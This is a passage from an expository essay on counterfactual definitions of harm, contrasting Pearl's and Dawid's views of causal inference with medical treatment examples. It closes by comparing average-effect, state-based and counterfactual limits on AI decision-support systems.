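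Quantum mechanics gives almost everything some chance of going differently, so Hájek concludes that most ordinary counterfactuals are false, including "if I were to jump, I would come down". He thinks people can still reasonably assert them. Stefánsson (2017) avoids Hájek's conclusion by proposing that there are unobservable facts about what would have happened, which no other facts explain. Such facts would give the family and the hospital something to be right or wrong about, but they wouldn't help anyone find out who is right.

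If Hájek is correct, almost nothing would count as harm under a definition that requires the victim to have been better off otherwise. The obvious repair is to use chances instead. Even if it is false that the clinician would have withheld the drug, it can be true that there would have been a 50% chance of it. The formula for expected harm already contains probabilities, so it could use that 50%. But the usual calculation of those probabilities starts from background factors that fully determine the choice, and no such factors exist if the choice was pure chance.

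### Causal inference without counterfactuals

The statistician Philip Dawid objected to this reliance on determinism in 2000, in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals*. He argued that individual counterfactuals rest on assumptions no evidence could support, and that causal inference doesn't need them. He called the table with two potential outcomes per patient a "metaphysical array", because nobody can see a complete row. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) recounts the dispute that followed.

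In Dawid's alternative, a doctor forecasts a patient's chance of survival with the drug and without it. Both forecasts are hypothetical, since the patient has not yet been treated, and data on similar patients can support both. The doctor compares them and picks the better option, without needing to know whether a patient who died on the drug would have lived without it. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid said that the potential-outcome approach often gives the same answers as his own. For other problems, he thought its answers were meaningless: "really you're just getting out some arbitrary assumptions you put in".

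Shpitser and Pearl reply that one has to analyse counterfactuals to find out which are testable. A ban on the notation would exclude good questions along with bad ones. They point out that what is testable depends on what scientists know. If every equation in a system is linear, so that an extra unit of a dose changes everyone's outcome by the same amount, data can determine every counterfactual about the system. An untestable counterfactual is then a sign that scientists know too little about the mechanism, rather than a meaningless question.

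Both sides are right about different counterfactuals. In the medical model from the first section, 60% of the patients who took the drug would have survived without it. Pearl would call this a counterfactual about treated patients. Dawid can describe the same number as the survival rate without the drug among patients who intend to take it, which an experiment can measure. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes the same distinction. It agrees with Dawid that the pairing of the two outcomes is metaphysical, but disagrees about each outcome taken separately, because experiments can refute claims about either column of the table.

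Some statisticians who use potential outcomes share part of Dawid's worry. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) objects to a standard assumption in Pearl's models, that the background factors behind different variables are independent. No one can test this assumption, and it yields answers to causal questions that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could settle.

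### Chance that no hidden factor removes

Pearl treats chance in a causal model as ignorance of the background factors, so adding the missing variables would make any model deterministic. Beckers shows that adding them may not make a model deterministic, even if the world is deterministic at the finest level of detail.

In a simplified version of the argument, a clinician's brain can be in one of three indivisible states, each leading to a different treatment. A model records only whether the brain is in state 1. If it isn't, the model doesn't determine which of the other two treatments will follow. Adding a variable that separates state 2 from state 3 would remove this uncertainty, but in these models any value of one variable must be able to occur with any value of another. The new variable would therefore also need two possible values in state 1, which has no finer detail for them to describe.

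Beckers answers the natural suggestion to choose better variables and record all three states by arguing that nobody has a rule for recognising good variables that doesn't assume determinism from the start. Many useful concepts, such as inflation or gratitude, also have no agreed translation into microscopic states.

Beckers agrees with Dawid that some chance is irreducible and with Pearl that counterfactuals still make sense. The proposed compromise applies when a model includes every real cause of an outcome and some chance remains. The actual outcome then provides no evidence about what chance would have produced under another action, so the two potential outcomes are independent. Dawid briefly suggested this in 2000, and others have reached the same idea in different ways.

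Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil's example of Russian roulette, which Beckers discusses, shows how much the choice matters. One gun has six chambers and another has seven, each gun holds a single bullet, and the player spins the cylinder before firing. A player picks the six-chamber gun and dies. If the two guns' spins are independent, the player would have had a 6/7 chance of surviving with the other gun. If we instead assume that anyone who would die with the seven-chamber gun would also die with the six-chamber gun, the chance is only 1/7. Both assumptions fit the death rates of 1 in 6 and 1 in 7. Independence is more plausible here because we know how spinning works.

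If a clinician has an 80% chance of prescribing a drug when the AI recommends it and a 50% chance otherwise, how likely is it that a clinician who followed a recommendation would have prescribed the drug without it? Assuming independence, the chance is 50%. The assumption that recommendations never deter anyone gave 62.5%. Beckers's figure of 50% is correct only if 80% and 50% are this clinician's own chances once every cause is in the model. If they are averages over cautious and eager clinicians, the prescription is evidence that this clinician is eager, and the figure should be higher.

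Independence also has an awkward consequence when an action barely matters. An inert pill isn't a cause of death, so Beckers's method leaves the patient's outcome unchanged and the expected harm is 0. But if the pill lowers the chance of survival from 50% to 49.9999%, and the rest is pure chance, it is a cause. The outcomes with and without the pill then become independent, and the expected harm jumps to about 0.25, even though the average effect is only one in a million. Anyone who finds that jump absurd has a reason to doubt that independence is right for every kind of chance.

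Beckers accepts that the method is practical only when we know that a model is complete, as we may for systems we built, such as AI systems. Even then, we have to choose a level of description. An engineer who replays a language model with its saved random numbers gets one definite answer about what it would have written. Beckers regards those numbers as an implementation detail and would report a probability instead. The clinician has no saved random numbers, so for that part of the hospital case a probability may be all there is to know.

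### A drug with the same trial results for men and women

Whether or not there is a fact about what would have happened, people still have to choose treatments. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that the best choice can depend on counterfactuals. They imagine a deadly disease and a drug that does equally well in a trial with men and with women. Outside the trial, people decide for themselves whether to take it:

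| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Survive in the trial with the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Survive in the trial without it | 21% | 21% |
| Choose the drug outside the trial | 70% | 70% |
| Survive among those who choose it | 27% | 70% |
| Survive among those who decline it | 70% | 70% |

The trial alone shows only that, of every 100 men, the drug would kill between 0 and 21 who would otherwise live. Records from outside the trial narrow this range to exactly 21. They show that 70 men choose the drug, of whom 49 live, and 30 decline it, of whom 21 live. The trial shows that 49 would live if all 100 took the drug. The men who choose it already account for all 49, so none of the 30 who decline it would survive on it. The drug would therefore kill the 21 who survive without it. By the same reasoning, none of the 70 who choose the drug would live without it, so it saves 49.

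For women, the same calculation shows that the drug saves 28 in 100 and kills no one. Mueller and Pearl conclude that men and women need different treatment policies, although the trial shows no difference between the sexes.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". Suppose a doctor takes "first, do no harm" to mean that killing one patient is as bad as failing to save three. Of every 100 men, the drug saves 49 and kills 21. The doctor counts the 21 deaths as 63, which is more than 49, and withholds the drug, so 21% of men survive instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

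They would rather find out more about the patient. In this example, a doctor could ask each man whether he wants the drug. If only those who want it get it, 49 + 21 = 70 in 100 survive. Women do best if all of them take it, whatever their preference, since 49% then survive, compared with 40% when they choose for themselves. The doctor can work out both policies by comparing survival rates among people with the same preference, without asking who would have lived otherwise.

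### When the two analyses agree

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, turned this observation into a theorem. They argue that Mueller and Pearl's comparison was unfair because only the counterfactual analysis used the records from outside the trial. An interventional analysis that also uses those records detects the harm and identifies the group that suffers it, since it shows that the drug lowers survival by 70 percentage points among men who would decline it and raises survival by 70 points among men who would choose it.

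The theorem covers a treatment that people either get or don't get and an outcome such as life or death. It has two parts:

- Trial data alone prove that the treatment kills someone who would have lived exactly when they prove that it lowers average survival.
- Trial data and outside records together prove this exactly when they prove that the treatment lowers average survival among those who would choose it or among those who would decline it.

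Four conditions have to hold:

1. People who receive a treatment fare, on average, as they would if someone had assigned it to them.
2. The trial assigns treatment at random.
3. Outside the trial, people get the treatment they intend to take.
4. People inside and outside the trial are alike in both their intentions and their potential outcomes.

Mueller and Pearl's own calculation relies on the same conditions, and the fourth is hard to meet. Dawid and Senn give the example of a large arthritis trial called TARGET. Some of its centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen, and others compared it with ibuprofen, under nearly identical rules. But the patients in the two parts differed noticeably at the start, and those who took lumiracoxib had different results in each part. If two parts of one trial differ this much, a trial and a set of hospital records will probably differ more.

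The neat figures in the example are also unusual, because data can determine the exact share of people killed only when each group has an option with a completely predictable result. Here, every man who wants the drug would die without it, and every man who declines it would die with it. Sarvet and Stensrud remark on how unusually well these patients avoided certain death.

The theorem is about whether data prove that some harm occurs, not how much. Failing to prove harm also doesn't prove there is none. Treatments 1 and 2 pass an interventional check, but the bounds from the same trials allow for each to kill up to 20 in 100. The bounds give someone who cares about those possible deaths information that the average doesn't.

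How to act on such a range is less clear. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) takes the drug example and subtracts twice the harm from the gain in survival, which is equivalent to the doctor's three-to-one rule. The gain is 28 points, so the doctor should prescribe the drug only if it kills fewer than 14 in 100. The trial data are consistent with any number from 0 to 21, so they leave the decision open. They justify treatment only if the doctor subtracts less than 1.33 times the harm. For doctors who subtract more, the paper settles the case by adding an assumption, so Dawid's complaint applies again.

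### What harm aversion costs

The dispute comes down to whether a death that a treatment causes should count for more than a death that it fails to prevent. Suppose a new treatment cures 85% of patients and kills the other 15%, who are allergic to it. As before, half of all patients would recover untreated, and the allergy is equally common among them and the rest. The harm is therefore 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. An agent that subtracts harm once from survival compares it with treatment 1 like this:

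| | Treatment 1 | New treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Survive, out of 100 | 80 | 85 |
| Live only because of it | 30 | 42.5 |
| Die only because of it | 0 | 7.5 |
| Survival minus harm | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| The same, with the most harm a trial allows | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The agent rejects the new treatment, and five more patients in every 100 die. It would do the same for any weight on harm above two thirds. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023), which began their exchange with Mueller and Pearl, concludes more generally that when policymakers optimise this kind of score, more people will usually die. It adds that nobody could check afterwards whether the policy achieved its aim, because no patient ever learns whether the treatment saved them or made no difference.

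In the last row of the table, an agent that knows only the trial results and assumes the most harm they allow prefers the new treatment. So the same aversion to harm leads to opposite choices depending on how patients' outcomes pair up.

An agent that withholds the new treatment to protect patients from harm makes a choice that every patient in this case would have reason to refuse. They all face the same gamble, since none of them knows whether they are allergic or would recover untreated, and each is more likely to survive if given the treatment. This holds even though most people accept some version of the argument for harm aversion, which is that a person killed by a doctor has a complaint that a person the doctor could not save does not have.

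This reply is weaker when different people bear the risk and get the benefit. If an AI system helps applicants who had no adviser but replaces better help for those who had one, the second group has no reason to accept the trade. But these applicants can often be identified in advance, for example by asking whether an adviser has already taken on their case. An average for that group would then show the loss.

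More information can also remove the conflict. If a test could detect the allergy, doctors could give treatment 1 to allergic patients and the new treatment to everyone else. If the allergy is unrelated to resistance to treatment 1, survival would rise to 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 97%, with no harm. An agent that ignores harm and one that penalises it would both choose this policy.

Counterfactuals are harder to replace in questions of blame and compensation, which concern past decisions rather than future ones. Sarvet and Stensrud suggest that American malpractice law, on one reading, could manage without them. On that reading, a doctor is liable only if the patient was certain to die with the treatment and certain to live without it, and experiments could test both claims. But this doesn't help a court that has to decide whether the treatment more likely than not made the difference. For a death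 on treatment 1 or treatment 2, the survival rates are consistent with any probability from 0% to 100% that it did. Dawid himself admitted in the 2023 interview that he hadn't been able to "escape counterfactuals, which annoys me".

### Limits that need no individual counterfactual

Developers who want a safety rule they can check can replace a limit on counterfactual harm in two main ways. They can limit an AI system's average effects, for example by requiring that it not lower survival in any group of patients that doctors can recognise. Or they can limit the states it may bring about, as Ammann proposes for specifications that need no baseline.

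| | Limit on average effects | Limit on reachable states | Limit on counterfactual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to check it | A randomised trial | Monitoring, or a proof about a single run | A trial plus an assumption about pairing |
| Does it need a baseline? | Yes, for the group | No | Yes, for each person |
| Can it separate treatments 1 and 2? | Only with a test for the allergy | Only with a test for the allergy | Yes, if the assumption is right |
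| Does it separate killing from failing to save? | No | No | Yes |

Experiments can check a limit on average harm, but precise checks need large samples. Suppose about 80% of patients survive and the AI makes no difference. A trial would need about 8,700 patients in each arm to have an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that survival falls by no more than one percentage point. Each additional group of patients that the rule protects needs its own sample. Applying the rule to smaller groups brings it closer to limiting individual harm, and Dawid and Senn note that if doctors knew enough to predict each patient's outcome perfectly, the average and individual effects would be the same. Without that knowledge, the rule lets gains for some people in a group offset losses for others. Problems with the trial, such as the AI indirectly affecting the control arm, also affect the rule.

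A limit on states can apply to every case. For example, software can block any recommendation that exceeds the maximum licensed dose, or that includes a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy, before the clinician sees it. This works well when a state is almost always bad, as an overdose is, but badly when the bad state is common anyway. A rule that no patient may die would forbid both treatments as well as doing nothing, which is the worst of the three options. A limit on states also applies equally to a patient whom the AI made worse and one who arrived in that condition.

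A developer can impose both limits, since they tend to miss different things, but both can still miss the same loss. The housing applicant who gets 50 from the AI instead of 80 from the adviser is above the earlier minimum of 40, and the average stays within its limit if other applicants gain enough. If nothing distinguishes that applicant in advance, only a claim about what the adviser would have done can reveal the loss of 30.
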